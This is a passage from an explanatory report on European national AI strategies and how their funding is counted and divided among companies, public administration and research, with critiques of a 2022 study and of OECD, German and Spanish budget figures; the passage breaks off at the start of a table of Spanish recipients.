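# How European national AI strategies divide their money between companies, public administration and research

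## National AI strategies and the kinds of money figures they contain

A national AI strategy is a government document that sets out a country's aims for artificial intelligence (AI) and the measures meant to achieve them. Typical measures include research funding, help for companies that build or adopt AI, computing centres, training, and AI projects in public services. Finland published the first strategy in the European Union in 2017, according to the country table in the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of all 27 member states. France, Germany and Sweden followed in 2018, eighteen more states between 2019 and 2021, Belgium in 2022 and Romania in 2024.

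Many governments include sums of money in their national AI strategies, though only 12 of the 27 have a dedicated AI budget. The sums are hard to compare because some governments publish what they have promised and others what they have paid, and because ministries may classify the same grant differently, as research or as support for industry. This is partly due to how the strategies were developed.

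### What the Commission asked for

In April 2018 all EU member states and Norway signed a declaration of cooperation on AI. Two weeks later the European Commission, the EU's executive, published *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, a communication (a policy paper without legal force) in which it proposed to draw up a joint plan with the member states by the end of the year. A major reason was that the Commission considered AI investment in the EU low and fragmented compared with the United States and China. It cited estimates by the consultancy McKinsey that private AI investment in 2016 was €2.4–3.2 billion in Europe, €6.5–9.7 billion in Asia and €12.1–18.6 billion in North America.

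The European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) encourages every member state to have a national AI strategy by mid-2019, or to add AI to another strategy, "outlining investment levels and implementation measures". It leaves the exact form and contents to each state. The Commission and the states were to agree on common investment parameters during 2019, after several governments had already written their strategies. Officials from the member states, Norway, Switzerland and the Commission worked on the plan from June to November 2018, and the Commission published it on 7 December as an annex to a shorter communication.

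So governments were asked for figures before they had an agreed way of producing them. The lack of an agreed method shows even in the Commission's own count. The covering communication, the European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), lists five states that already had a strategy "with a dedicated budget": France, Finland, Sweden, Germany and the United Kingdom, then still a member. Six years later, Sweden told the OECD that it had no dedicated AI strategy budget. Its government steers AI policy through allocations in the annual budget bill, and the Commission may well have counted these.

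The Commission and the member states revised the plan in 2021. The revised plan calls on states to use the Recovery and Resilience Facility (RRF), the EU's post-pandemic fund of grants and loans, for AI and to attract private investment alongside it. It also calls on them to update their strategies so that the planned investments happen, and to create tools for regular monitoring. Twenty-one governments told the OECD that they had considered the plan in at least some parts of their strategies, but they wanted more practical guidance. The OECD concluded that domestic agendas still largely drive the content of national AI policy.

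### The €20 billion target

The best-known figure in European AI policy is an EU-wide investment target of €20 billion. The European Commission aimed for a total of at least €20 billion in public and private investment over 2018–2020. It then wanted annual investment to rise to €20 billion during the following decade. The Commission put the public share of that yearly sum at €7 billion, from member states and its own programmes combined, which leaves about €13 billion to come from companies and private investors.

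Later wordings of the target differ. The OECD gives it as at least €20 billion a year by 2030. In May 2024 the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, gave it as €20 billion each year over the decade. Taken literally, the auditors' version adds up to €200 billion over ten years, while a steady rise from the 2018–2020 average of a little under €7 billion a year to €20 billion in 2030 adds up to about €140 billion. The Commission originally wrote "gradually reaching", which fits the steady rise better. Whether investment has reached the target level depends on what an estimate counts as AI.

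The target did not specify how much each country should contribute. The Commission committed €1.5 billion of its own over 2018–2020 and proposed at least €1 billion a year from 2021 to 2027. That leaves about €6 billion of the €7 billion in annual public money for national governments to provide, with no rule for dividing it among them. The European Court of Auditors found it unclear how the member states would contribute, and said that the EU therefore had no overview. It also called the targets vague and outdated, because they had not changed since 2018.

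The European Court of Auditors recommended that the Commission set national AI investment targets (Notícias ao Minuto, *The European Union must set national AI investment targets*) and tag and monitor AI spending consistently across the EU budget (eucrim, *European Court of Auditors' Special Report on EU Efforts*). Without a national target, a finance ministry has little reason to calculate its AI spending in a form that another ministry could check or add up. The OECD found that most governments have trouble isolating AI spending because AI measures are often part of wider digital programmes.

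### How many states have a strategy

In December 2024, the OECD reported that 24 of the 27 EU member states had a national AI strategy, based on a survey that all 27 answered and interviews with 23 of them. Croatia, Greece and Slovakia were still working on theirs. The European Court of Auditors had counted four states without a strategy in May 2024. Romania, which published its strategy that year, probably accounts for the difference.

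The three latecomers, Croatia, Slovakia and Greece, have since moved towards a national strategy, but none has clearly adopted one. HRT's *Habijan predstavio Nacionalni plan za razvoj umjetne inteligencije* (2026) reports that Croatia's minister for digital transformation, Damir Habijan, presented a draft national plan to 2032 on 16 October 2026 and opened 30 days of public consultation. In Slovakia, the ministry responsible for digital policy first presented an AI "vision", covered in TASR's *Informatisation Ministry Presents Its AI Vision for Slovakia*. A draft of the full strategy, with 13 co-authors, followed. Slides from ITAPA (2026), a Slovak conference on digital government, give August 2026 as the expected date of government approval, but it is unclear whether the government met that date. Greece has had a *Blueprint for Greece's AI Transformation* since 2024, but the OECD did not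 count it as a strategy.

The confirmed number of national AI strategies for late 2026 is therefore still 24, or 25 if the Slovak strategy was approved on time. This count is generous. It includes Latvia's 2020 strategy, which is out of date according to the OECD's own table, a Bulgarian document described as a "concept", and the AI plans that Finland and the Netherlands have merged into broader digital strategies.

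The countries that adopted AI strategies early are now on their second or third. Luxembourg launched a new strategy in May 2025. Slovenia adopted one on 5 March 2026 that runs to 2030, according to the Government of Slovenia's *193rd regular session of the Government of the Republic of Slovenia* (2026). Portugal approved a national AI agenda with an action plan for 2026–2030, which Lomba describes in *National Artificial Intelligence Agenda 2026-2030* for the law firm PLMJ. Adding up figures from successive strategies can count the same money twice. Slovenia's previous programme ran to 2025, and the government was preparing to extend it to 2026, so money for 2026 could appear under both documents.

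### Announced, committed, spent, leveraged

National AI strategies and the press coverage of them contain four kinds of money figures. An *announced amount* is a sum a government says it will provide, before any budget law or contract binds it to do so. A *budget commitment* is money a budget or funding decision has reserved for a purpose. *Expenditure* is money the government has paid out. *Leverage* is the private or other money a public contribution is supposed to attract.

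An invented example shows how much these figures can differ. In January 2026 a prime minister announces €100 million for AI over five years and says companies will add another €150 million. Newspapers report a "€250 million AI plan". At this point no university or company can claim any of the money. Over the next three years parliament reserves €70 million in its budgets. The other €30 million was to come from an EU programme, which rejected the application. The ministry then holds competitions, signs grant agreements and pays in instalments as the projects deliver. By the end of 2028 it has paid out €40 million, and the participating companies have added €25 million.

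| Kind of figure | In the invented case, at the end of 2028 |
|---|---|
| Announced amount | €100 million |
| Budget commitment | €70 million |
| Expenditure | €40 million |
| Leverage | €150 million expected, €25 million so far |

A journalist could describe this programme as worth €250 million, €100 million, €70 million or €40 million and cite a document for each figure. If a neighbouring country reports that it has spent €60 million on AI, it appears to be behind when compared with the €100 million headline, although it has paid out 50% more. The gap between €70 million and €40 million is not in itself a sign of failure, because payments normally lag behind commitments while projects are running. That lag does not explain the €30 million of the headline figure that never reached a budget.

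Croatia is a current example of an announced amount. The draft plan that Habijan presented includes €932.1 million up to 2032, of which €382.1 million falls in a first action plan to 2028. Less than six weeks later, tportal's *Umjetna inteligencija postaje jedan od prioriteta Hrvatske* (2026) put the total at €936.1 million, still describing it as money that Croatia plans to invest. A total can change in this way while a plan is in draft. The Croatian parliament has also not yet voted on budgets for most of the period the plan covers.

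For the other countries, the sums governments reported to the OECD are mostly commitments rather than expenditure, and they may include EU and private money. EU money from the RRF can therefore be counted twice, in a national total and in an EU total.

Leverage needs the most care, because governments can include private money in a headline figure before anyone outside government has agreed to pay. In some cases, the private money has at least been recorded. The European Commission cited two public-private partnerships, in robotics and in big data, that combined €1.2 billion of public money with €3.2 billion from industry over 2014–2020, or roughly €2.70 of private money for each public euro. The yearly €20 billion target implies a lower ratio, about €1.90. But robotics firms spend money on robotics anyway, and the ratio does not show how much of the €3.2 billion industry would have spent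 without the partnerships. The European Court of Auditors found that the Commission later increased EU spending on AI research but did not significantly boost private co-financing.

### Companies, public administration and research

Once we know what kind of figure a sum is, we can ask where the money goes. Support for companies includes grants, loans, tax relief and equity investment for firms that develop or adopt AI. Money for public administration pays for AI in ministries, agencies, courts and municipalities, including the related data work and staff training. Research money goes to universities and public institutes for projects, posts, doctoral places and equipment.

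Governments rarely divide their AI spending into companies, public administration and research. The revised Coordinated Plan has four pillars, and one of them, excellence "from lab to market", covers both university research and support for start-ups. The public sector is in a different pillar, listed with other high-impact sectors such as healthcare, robotics and agriculture. In Croatia's draft, HRT reported, the largest part of the money is for research, innovation and the development of the economy, which could mean mostly laboratories or mostly firms. The first Croatian action plan also provides for AI training for 5,000 civil servants, 10,000 teachers and 7,000 citizens. Training for civil servants clearly belongs under public administration, and training for teachers might too, if schools count as part of the state. Training for citizens fits none of the three headings, so an accurate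 breakdown needs a category for other spending.

A harder problem is that "where the money goes" can refer to either the *recipient*, the body that gets the payment, or the *beneficiary*, whoever the funder wants to help. Suppose a ministry wants to make a machine-tool company more competitive, and gives €10 million to a joint project between the company and a university. The university gets €6 million to develop software that spots faulty parts on a production line, and the company gets €4 million to install and test it in its factory. The grant is 60 per cent research and 40 per cent support for companies if it is sorted by recipient, but entirely support for companies if it is sorted by beneficiary.

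Payment records are enough to identify the recipients if they list every partner. If they show only the university as project leader, the same grant is counted entirely as research. Identifying the beneficiary requires a judgement about the grant's purpose, and people can reasonably disagree. The university's researchers will publish papers and train doctoral students with that €6 million, so an official in the science ministry would probably want to count some of it as research.

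## A 2022 study that sorted the money statements in fifteen strategies

Foffano, Scantamburlo and Cortés (2022) tried to sort the money in fifteen national AI strategies by purpose. In *Investing in AI for social good*, they picked out the passages that give a sum of money and labelled each one. They wanted to know whether governments pay for the "human-centric" AI that the European Commission promotes, and they assumed that a sum in a strategy is a sign of real commitment. They were not studying the division between companies, public administration and research, but their results bear on it because their labels include "private" and "public". They printed every passage they used, with its country and page number, so anyone can check the counts, and doing so changes the results considerably.

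### How the researchers selected and labelled the passages

Foffano and colleagues collected the strategies available between May and August 2020, when 22 countries had at least a final draft. They kept official documents from EU member states that they could read in English. That left fifteen strategies, from Austria, Belgium, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Portugal, Slovakia, Spain and Sweden. The documents run from 12 pages (Sweden) to 154 (France).

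The researchers meant to exclude drafts and action plans, but they applied the word "official" loosely. The Slovak document is an action plan for digital transformation in general. The French one is a report that the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani wrote for the prime minister. In the Belgian one, a coalition called AI4Belgium writes that Belgium does not yet have an AI strategy.

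A passage had to meet three conditions to be included:

1. It gives a clear sum of money.
2. The country itself is making the investment.
3. The investment falls in the year of publication or later.

Two researchers read the documents separately. Each selected passages and made up labels as she read instead of using a fixed list, an approach known as grounded theory. They then compared their results and dropped five labels that did not meet the conditions, for example because the money came entirely from the EU or the investment predated the strategy.

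This left 49 statements. Each has one of 18 narrow labels ("first-order codes"), such as "employee training" or "supercomputing", and the researchers grouped these labels into eight broad categories. Eleven countries had at least one statement, while the Czech Republic, Luxembourg, Portugal and Slovakia had none.

### The counts and the authors' conclusion

The first three columns of this table are the study's own results. The last column comes from counting the entries in its appendix by country.

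| Category | Statements | Narrow labels it contains | From Denmark or the Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 12 | Employee training 6, educational funds 4, AI literacy for citizens 2 | 9 |
| National funds | 11 | Current investment 6, future investment 5 | 4 |
| Private | 8 | Investment in companies 8 | 5 |
| Innovation | 7 | Digital technology 4, cybersecurity 1, data collection 1, supercomputing 1 | 6 |
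| Public | 5 | AI research 4, local administrations 1 | 2 |
| Cooperation | 3 | Between public bodies 1, public–private 1, international 1 | 3 |
| Society | 2 | Social impact 1, digital welfare 1 | 2 |
| International representation | 1 | National promotion 1 | 0 |

Foffano and colleagues concluded that the strategies mention social good more than they fund it. "Public", "society", "education" and "services" are among the 30 most frequent words in the fifteen documents, but the documents commit few sums to such purposes. Education was the only policy area recommended by the Commission that attracted what the researchers call significant investment. Belgium, Denmark, Luxembourg, Malta and Spain each planned an ethics committee, but none gave a budget for it. The researchers found no sum explicitly meant for using AI on social problems.

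The missing budgets for ethics committees support this argument better than the word count does, because there a government made a specific promise without stating its cost. The word "public" also appears in "public–private partnership", and according to the study itself, the words would need to be analysed in context.

The text of the 2022 study gives the number of countries with education money as seven in one place and five in another. *European Strategy on AI*, an earlier workshop paper by Foffano, Scantamburlo and colleagues with otherwise identical counts, gives seven and four. The table and the appendix support five: Denmark, Finland, France, Malta and the Netherlands.

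### Two countries supply most of the statements

Denmark accounts for 18 of the 49 statements and the Netherlands for 13, which together make up 63 per cent. Malta has five, Belgium four, Germany and Finland two each, and Austria, France, Lithuania, Spain and Sweden one each.

The ranking of the categories depends heavily on the Netherlands, which accounts for seven of the twelve education statements. Without it, education drops from first place to joint fourth, with five statements, behind national funds (ten), private (six) and innovation (six).

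A strategy's length does not explain how many money statements it contains. The Danish strategy has 74 pages and 18 statements, the Finnish one 76 pages and two, and the French one 154 pages and one. Whether a strategy also describes related programmes seems to matter more. The Danish government's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains 24 initiatives, for which the government earmarked DKK 60 million (about €8 million) over 2019–2027. That earmark is one of the 18 statements, and most of the others concern money from elsewhere, such as the defence ministry's cybersecurity budget or a fund for adult education.

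So a high count mostly reflects how a government writes its strategy. Foffano and colleagues instead argue that their findings fit an estimate that AI investment per head in 2018 was higher in northern countries, including Denmark, Finland, Ireland, the Netherlands and Sweden. The fit is poor, because Ireland is not among the fifteen countries, and Finland and Sweden together have only three statements.

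### What the entries describe

Three of the eight "private" statements describe the same Danish pool of DKK 20 million (€2.7 million) for companies whose business is based on AI. The Danish government mentions it once in an overview of the main initiatives and twice in the chapter on investment. In two of the three passages the figure is DKK 40 million, because private investors are expected to match the public money.

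DKK 20 million appears as €3.1 million in the overview and €2.7 million in the later chapter, so a reader could easily take these for different funds. The first conversion uses about 6.5 kroner to the euro, but the true rate was close to 7.5.

Without the repeats, the category contains six measures. One, from Malta, gives only the typical size of a repayable advance (about €200,000) and no total budget. Another is €3.8 million that a regional fund in the Dutch province of Limburg had already paid out. A third is a €65 million Dutch programme for start-ups of every kind.

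**Public.** The five "public" statements are an odd collection:

| Country | Sum | What the money is |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | €349.9 million | Federal funding for AI research in 2012–2017 |
| Denmark | DKK 23 billion (€3.1 billion) | The whole public research budget for 2019, in all subjects |
| Denmark | DKK 200 million (€27 million) | A planned fund for new technology in municipalities and regions |
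| Lithuania | €6.5 million | Academic AI research projects |
| Sweden | SEK 1 billion (about €100 million) | A donation to AI research by the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation |

Four of the five statements are about research. Austria's money does not meet the study's third condition because it predates the country's 2018 strategy. Sweden's does not meet the second because it comes from a private foundation. Denmark's DKK 23 billion funds research in all subjects, including medicine and history.

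Only the remaining statement, on the Danish fund for municipalities and regions, is about public administration. The same fund also appears under "society", where the passage gives its total, including earlier initiatives, as DKK 410 million. Anyone who cites "eight private, five public" as a sign that governments favour companies over their own administration is comparing six measures for companies with one for administration.

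The study divides national funds into current investments, which are packages already running, and future investments, which are projections or packages that end in later years. Germany's programme to 2025 fits the second definition, but the study labels it "current". It also labels Spain's €114 million "current", though that sum covers 457 projects that the state had already financed.

Of the five "future" statements, only Denmark's DKK 60 million is money that a government had earmarked:

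- Belgium has two statements, both about the same call for at least €1 billion by 2030. AI4Belgium worked out that Belgium would need €80 million a year to match Finland, France and Germany per head. This is a coalition's recommendation and not an announced amount.
- Finland's €100 million a year is a recommendation too, for a permanent increase in innovation funding from 2019.
- The Netherlands' €48 million a year is a forecast of money from the EU.

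The Dutch figure of €48 million a year is a projection of EU funding from the Dutch government's *Strategic Action Plan for Artificial Intelligence* (2019). According to the plan, Dutch organisations won €61 million of the €986 million that the EU's research programme gave to AI projects in 2014–2017, and the projection assumes that they will keep this share of about 6 per cent. Foffano and her co-authors excluded other entries because the money came entirely from the EU, so they should have excluded this one too.

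In an appendix to the same plan, the Dutch government estimates its own funding for AI research and innovation at about €45 million a year and breaks it down by ministry and scheme. That figure would have suited the study much better, but none of the 49 statements includes it.

The government's headline figure is missing too. NL Times' *Thousands turn out for World Summit AI as Netherlands unveils €192 million* (2019) reported that the state secretary for economic affairs, Mona Keijzer, put AI spending at €64 million for 2019 and promised to double it the next year. The €45 million and an €18 million supercomputer add up to €63 million, which may be roughly how the ministry reached €64 million.

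None of the twelve education statements describes money reserved for AI. One Dutch entry, €60 million over five years, is meant to attract more vocational students to agriculture, hospitality and recreation. France's only statement in the study is €15 billion for vocational training over 2018–2022, mainly for low-skilled jobseekers and for young people without work or a school place. The Commission had listed France among the states with a dedicated AI budget, but none of that budget appears in the count.

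The claim that education attracted significant investment is therefore doubtful, at least if it means AI education. The broader conclusion still holds and is even stronger, because excluding general training schemes leaves less money for the social side of AI than the study reported.

Besides the company pool, the Danish welfare fund and the Belgian €1 billion, one more item appears twice. Under "innovation", one Danish statement lists DKK 215 million and DKK 80 million for research funds, and another lists their total, DKK 295 million. Counting each repeated item once reduces the 49 statements to 44 measures.

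### Why a count of statements is not a share of money

Twelve of the 49 statements, or 24 per cent, fall under education. That is a share of the statements, not of the money, because each statement counts as one whatever the sum in it. The sums range from close to €30 billion of investment in digital transformation that a Belgian investment pact had identified to a grant of DKK 5.8 million (€0.8 million) for a project on algorithms at Aalborg University in Denmark. The first sum is nearly 40,000 times the second.

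Within a category, too, the number of statements doesn't reflect the amount of money. Germany planned to raise the yearly investment of KfW, its state development bank, in venture capital and venture debt funds to €200 million by 2020. That is more than 70 times the entire Danish company pool, yet the German plan accounts for one statement in the "private" category and the Danish pool for three.

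Adding up the sums instead would not give a usable share either. Flanders planned to spend €30 million a year, Denmark's DKK 60 million covers nine years, and the Finnish proposal has no end date. The sums also mix commitments with wishes. Most of the total would come from the Belgian €30 billion and the French €15 billion, which have little to do with AI in particular. Calculating shares in euros requires budgets and funding decisions.

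There is a further difficulty for anyone interested in companies, administration and research. The study's categories follow several principles at once: "private" refers to who benefits, "innovation" to an activity and "national funds" to a type of figure. As a result, at least ten statements about research are scattered over four categories:

- "Society" has one, a Dutch programme on how digital technology affects work.
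- "Cooperation" has two, a Dutch call for research on responsible AI and the Aalborg grant.
- "Innovation" has three, the Danish research funds (twice) and the Dutch supercomputer.
- "Public" has the four in the table above.

Money for companies is also spread across the study's categories. One "innovation" statement concerns more than DKK 600 million for technological services to Danish businesses. The Danish government links this money to its contracts with seven technology institutes, which receive the funds although businesses are the beneficiaries. The study's totals therefore don't show how money is divided between companies, public administration and research, and working that out would require sorting all the statements again.

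The study is more reliable as evidence of what governments had written down by mid-2020. Four of the fifteen documents had no sum that met the conditions, and no government gave a sum for ethical oversight. The sums that the strategies did give were often for programmes much wider than AI. The appendix, with its full quotations, is arguably more useful than the counts based on it.

### Stated limits and later studies

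Foffano and colleagues acknowledge that the strategies differ too much in structure and detail for a full comparison. They kept only passages with a budget, because they regard a budget as a stronger commitment than a general intention. They accept that the results may not match actual investment in the EU and suggest adding estimates from the market. In the workshop paper, they say more frankly that the result is not representative of Europe and that some governments may have chosen to leave sums out.

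Foffano, Scantamburlo and Cortés do not discuss the repeated entries or the ones that break the study's own conditions. The journal later published their correction (2022), which changes only their university affiliations.

The study is also limited by the age of its fifteen documents, which all date from 2017 to 2019, before the RRF existed and before the early adopters wrote their second and third strategies. It called for a follow-up on what became of the planned investments, but nobody appears to have published one or repeated the analysis on the newer strategies.

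It would be difficult, for the reasons the OECD gave, and EU-level figures are no clearer. According to Open Future's June 2026 report *From frameworks to factories*, headline figures mix political targets, private pledges and binding commitments, and there is no common EU method for tagging AI spending.

*Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) covers far more countries than the 2022 study, in Europe and elsewhere. It sorts the contents of their strategies into policy elements, such as support for national AI research, investment in AI businesses, AI in the public sector and funding for AI education. This can help to compare what governments say they want to do, but not how much they spend on it.

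*Hungary and AI* (2025) instead traces the money behind the 22 goals of a single strategy. It finds HUF 1,896 billion (about €4.65 billion) of known public investment. Three projects make up more than 97 per cent of this: smart electricity grids (€2.56 billion), a digital identity system (€1.80 billion) and digital healthcare (€160 million). Many of the other goals had little or no budget information. As with the French training money, most of the Hungarian total pays for things that may use AI but that few people would call AI spending. Energy companies such as E.ON also helped to finance the grids, so the largest item is not purely public.

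## How national packages are built, and how much is planned or already spent

The OECD's 2024 survey has the broadest set of figures on national AI budgets. Its results were published on 10 November 2025, and even the newest sums are about two years old. The chapter *Set enabling conditions for AI development and uptake in the European Union* gives annual figures for twelve states. These are the governments' own estimates, and most are commitments that may include EU and private money.

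| State | € million a year | Period | What lies behind the figure | € per head a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 482.8–625 | 2018–2025 | €5 billion programme | 5.80–7.50 |
| France | 250, plus 750 from other sources | 2022–2025 | €4 billion in total | 3.70, or 14.60 with the other sources |
| Italy | at least 266.7 | 2024–2026 | €800 million, without a dedicated budget | 4.50 |
| Czechia | 107.7 | 2025–2030 | €753.7 million in a digital programme | 9.90 |
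| Spain | 100 | 2021–2025 | €500 million | 2.10 |
| Estonia | 31.7 | 2024–2026 | €95 million | 23.10 |
| Slovenia | 22.5 | 2021–2025 | €112.7 million | 10.60 |
| Bulgaria | 5–20 | Not given | Estimated range | 0.80–3.10 |
| Portugal | 1–10 | 2019–2030 | Estimated range | 0.10–0.90 |
| Denmark | 4.4 | 2024–2027 | €17.5 million | 0.70 |
| Cyprus | 2.5 | Not given | AI strategy | 2.60 |
| Malta | 2.5 | Not given | Separate initiatives and a central budget | 4.40 |

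The last column is an addition to the OECD's data. It divides the yearly sum by the country's population at the start of 2024.

According to the OECD, twelve states have a dedicated AI budget, the same number as gave an annual figure, but the two groups don't quite match. Italy gave an annual figure but said that it had no dedicated budget. The individual entries list eleven states with a dedicated budget.

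### Converting the totals

Most of the yearly figures are plain averages. The upper end of the German range, €625 million, is the €5 billion promised for 2018–2025 divided by eight years. The lower end, €482.8 million, is the €3.38 billion Germany had assigned to projects by mid-2024 divided by seven years. The range therefore reflects the difference between average promised and average assigned funding, rather than changes from year to year.

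To get from there to a figure per head, divide €625 million by 83.5 million inhabitants, which gives about €7.50.

The Czech figure of €107.7 million a year appears to be a mistake. It is €753.7 million divided by seven, but 2025–2030 is six years, which gives €125.6 million a year. More importantly, the €753.7 million seems to cover every active project in the country's digital programme. The narrower figure for research and development, €47.6–51.6 million a year in 2021–2023, is probably closer to what most people would call AI spending.

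Germany and France report by far the largest sums, but Estonia ranks first per head by a wide margin. Spain is fifth in the table by total budget but only about tenth per head. Even a small country needs a minimum of staff, data and computing, so a high figure per head doesn't necessarily mean that its researchers or companies are better funded.

The twelve figures add up to between €1.3 billion and €2.2 billion a year, depending on which end of each range is used and whether France's other sources are counted. The Commission's investment target leaves about €6 billion a year for national governments to provide. The comparison is rough, because fifteen states are missing, including the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden, and some of the money in the twelve figures is European. But the missing states would have to spend more than the other twelve combined to close the gap, which seems unlikely.

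### Forms that a package takes

Germany set up a single federal programme. The cabinet named a total, parliament put money into the budget, and the ministries divided it among themselves. Spain made its AI strategy a component of its national recovery plan, so the EU's Recovery and Resilience Facility (RRF) pays for it and the EU's deadlines apply.

Slovenia combined national and European money in its €112.7 million programme for 2021–2025. The RRF was to pay about €13 million a year, or €65 million in all. This is about 58 per cent of the total, though the OECD describes it as about half. The remaining €9.5 million a year had to come from other sources, mainly the national budget.

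In November 2024 Poland's government said it would create an AI fund of PLN 1 billion (about €235 million) and an AI council to oversee projects across government. The OECD lists the fund as an announcement in its table and notes that Poland has no dedicated budget for its AI strategy. The government hasn't stated a period for the fund, so we can't calculate a yearly figure. The fund would come to about €6 per head if Poland spent it all in one year, close to Germany's level, or €1.30 per head a year if it spent the money over five years, which is less than Spain's level.

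Austria has no package, and each ministry pays for its own AI measures. The government tracks 65 measures under its 2024 implementation plan and told the OECD that it had completed 55 of them. Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg and the Netherlands also reported no dedicated budget.

Whether a country appears in the table, and how high it ranks, therefore depends partly on how its government organises its budget. Austria would also have a package if its ministries added up what they spend on the 65 measures, even though its total spending would be the same.

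### Germany: €5 billion announced, €3.5 billion provided

The German government adopted its AI strategy in November 2018. It announced €3 billion up to 2025 and put the first €500 million into the 2019 federal budget. In June 2020 it added €2 billion from a pandemic stimulus package, and in December the cabinet approved an updated strategy with the new total of €5 billion.

In 2024, members of parliament from the opposition CDU/CSU asked how much of the €5 billion had been used. The federal government answered in March that it had so far provided €3.5 billion in additional money (Bundesregierung, 2024). This consisted of €500 million in each of the budgets for 2019, 2020 and 2021, plus the €2 billion from the stimulus package. Ministries had paid out about €1.97 billion of this and committed a further €1.04 billion, leaving roughly €490 million not yet tied to any project.

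The shortfall is all in the original €3 billion, announced in 2018. The stimulus money arrived in full, but with less than two years of the programme left, only €1.5 billion of the original sum had reached a budget. The answer lists no new tranche after 2021.

The KI Bundesverband (2023), the German AI industry association, complained in summer 2023 that the government had spent only €1.28 billion by May of that year and was planning clear cuts to AI spending in its draft budget for 2024. The association has an interest in more funding, but its figure is consistent with the later one. Together they imply that the government spent €690 million in the following ten months, which is plausible because payments usually speed up as projects mature.

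The OECD's figure of €3.38 billion "spent" by 2024 is much harder to reconcile with the government's answer. If it meant payments, the ministries would have had to pay out €1.4 billion between March and June 2024, more than they had paid from the start of the programme to May 2023. The OECD's separate note on Germany better describes the €3.38 billion as money that "had been directed towards specific projects" by June 2024. Payments and commitments together were already €3.01 billion in March, so the €3.38 billion is almost certainly the June total of both and should not be cited as expenditure.

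Whether Germany spent less on AI than it promised depends on whether the €5 billion was meant to come on top of existing programmes. Ministries also pay for AI from their ordinary budgets. In a February 2024 answer to the AfD, another opposition party, the Bundesregierung put all federal investment in AI at €1.54 billion for 2022 and 2023. That is €770 million a year, more than the €625 million a year that the strategy implied. The government was therefore roughly on course if the €5 billion covered all federal AI spending, but fell well short if it was meant to be new money, as the word "additional" in the March answer suggests.

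The AfD's question also produced the best available division of German money. The members of parliament asked for four categories, and the government assigned what it clearly could:

| Purpose | 2022–2023 | Committed for 2024, as of February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Research funding | €730 million (47%) | €336 million (40%) |
| Start-ups and small and medium-sized companies | €209 million (14%) | €53 million (6%) |
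| Infrastructure | €182 million (12%) | €61 million (7%) |
| Professorships | €28 million (2%) | €26 million (3%) |
| Not clearly assignable | €391 million (25%) | €360 million (43%) |
| Total | €1,540 million | €836 million |

The last category is the unassigned money, calculated by subtracting the other categories from the total. For 2022–2023, research has the largest share however the unassigned money is divided. Research funding and professorships together make up 49 per cent, while companies would reach only 39 per cent even if they received all of the unassigned money. For 2024, research does not necessarily come first, because the unassigned part is larger than the research part. The apparent fall in support for companies may also be due to timing, since the 2024 column contains only what ministries had committed by February.

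The table omits public administration because nobody asked about it. Any federal money for AI in ministries and agencies is presumably counted under unassigned sums or infrastructure, so its share is unknown.

The large remainder is partly due to how Germany budgets. Bundesregierung's *Finanzierung digitaler Projekte* (2024), an answer to questions about digital projects, explains that the government pays for AI from many budget lines and often can't separate it from other subjects. The answer lists only projects with a clear focus on promoting AI. According to the OECD, there is also no published breakdown of the €3.5 billion by ministry. The research ministry is clearly a major funder, with an AI budget of more than €1.6 billion for the parliamentary term that began in 2021, according to an answer published by the Bundestag. Spread evenly over four years, that would be about half of all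 federal AI money.

"Research funding" in the German table describes what the money is for, and some of that money goes to companies. For example, the research ministry's €81 million scheme for AI in small and medium-sized companies supports projects that such companies lead, together with universities and start-ups. An official could reasonably enter it in either of the first two rows. The AI service centres (€64.7 million) are even harder to classify, because they provide computing power and advice to both companies and universities.

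Under the strategy, the government aimed to fund 100 new AI professorships by 2025. It reached that number in 2022 and had 150 by 2023. The table suggests that the professorships were a cheap part of the strategy, although some of them come from other research programmes and their cost may be in other rows.

The programme's term ended in 2025, but several federal schemes continue. A network of advice centres for smaller companies has €125 million for 2023–2026 from the European Social Fund, the federal government and the states. A €30 million programme for generative AI in smaller companies only began in 2025. High-performance computing at universities receives €62.5 million a year from the federal government and the states. These schemes do not form a successor package. In March 2024 the government told parliament that it had not finished planning for the years after 2024, and in September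 it declined to release detailed figures from its financial plan to 2028, which it treats as an internal document.

### Spain: an AI strategy paid for by the recovery plan

Sources give three different totals for Spain's first AI strategy. AIhub's *Spain launches national AI strategy* (2020) reported that in December 2020 the government announced €600 million of public investment for 2021–2023, with €330 million for AI and the data economy in the 2021 budget. The OECD gives €500 million for 2021–2025. The Government of Spain's *Componente 16 Estrategia nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2023), the chapter of the national recovery plan that contains the strategy, gives €540 million for 2021–2026.

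The yearly figures in the recovery plan explain the difference between the last two totals:

| 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €299.6 million | €113.8 million | €86.6 million | €21.25 million | €10 million | €8.75 million |

The first three years account for exactly €500 million of the €540 million total. The other €40 million appears to be for quantum chips, which the government added to the component in 2023 and scheduled for 2024–2026. All of the money comes from RRF grants.

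The government planned to invest more than half of the total in the first year, so that later investment could build on a strong start. It intended to invest all €500 million by the end of 2023, but according to the OECD, €390 million had reached beneficiaries by May 2024. The government carried the remaining €110 million over into its next strategy.

In June 2023 the cabinet moved €32 million from the economics ministry to the universities ministry for work on the AI strategy (ESMARTCITY, 2023). This is presumably the same €32 million that the OECD lists for fifteen research networks. The selection of those networks only began in 2024 and was not complete when the OECD wrote its note. A transfer between two ministries can look like spending in a budget report before any researcher has received money.

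The government also assumed that companies would add €3 for every public euro, which would bring the total to about €2 billion. It attributes this ratio to estimates by "various public and private agents" and doesn't name them. Its own grant rules make the ratio doubtful. If a grant covers 25 per cent of a €1 million development project, the basic rate, the company pays €750,000 and the ratio is three to one. But the rules allow up to 60 per cent for such projects and up to 80 per cent for industrial research, and the government said it would aim for the highest rates possible. At 60 per cent the company adds only 67 cents per public euro, and at 80 per cent only 25 cents. Much of the component also goes to universities and public centres, which don't need a private partner to match the money. For the average to reach three to one, companies would have to invest heavily outside the funded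 projects.

### Who receives the Spanish money

The Spanish recovery plan names the type of recipient for most measures but seldom the amount. Combining it with the sums in the OECD's note gives a partial division:

| Measure | Sum | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|
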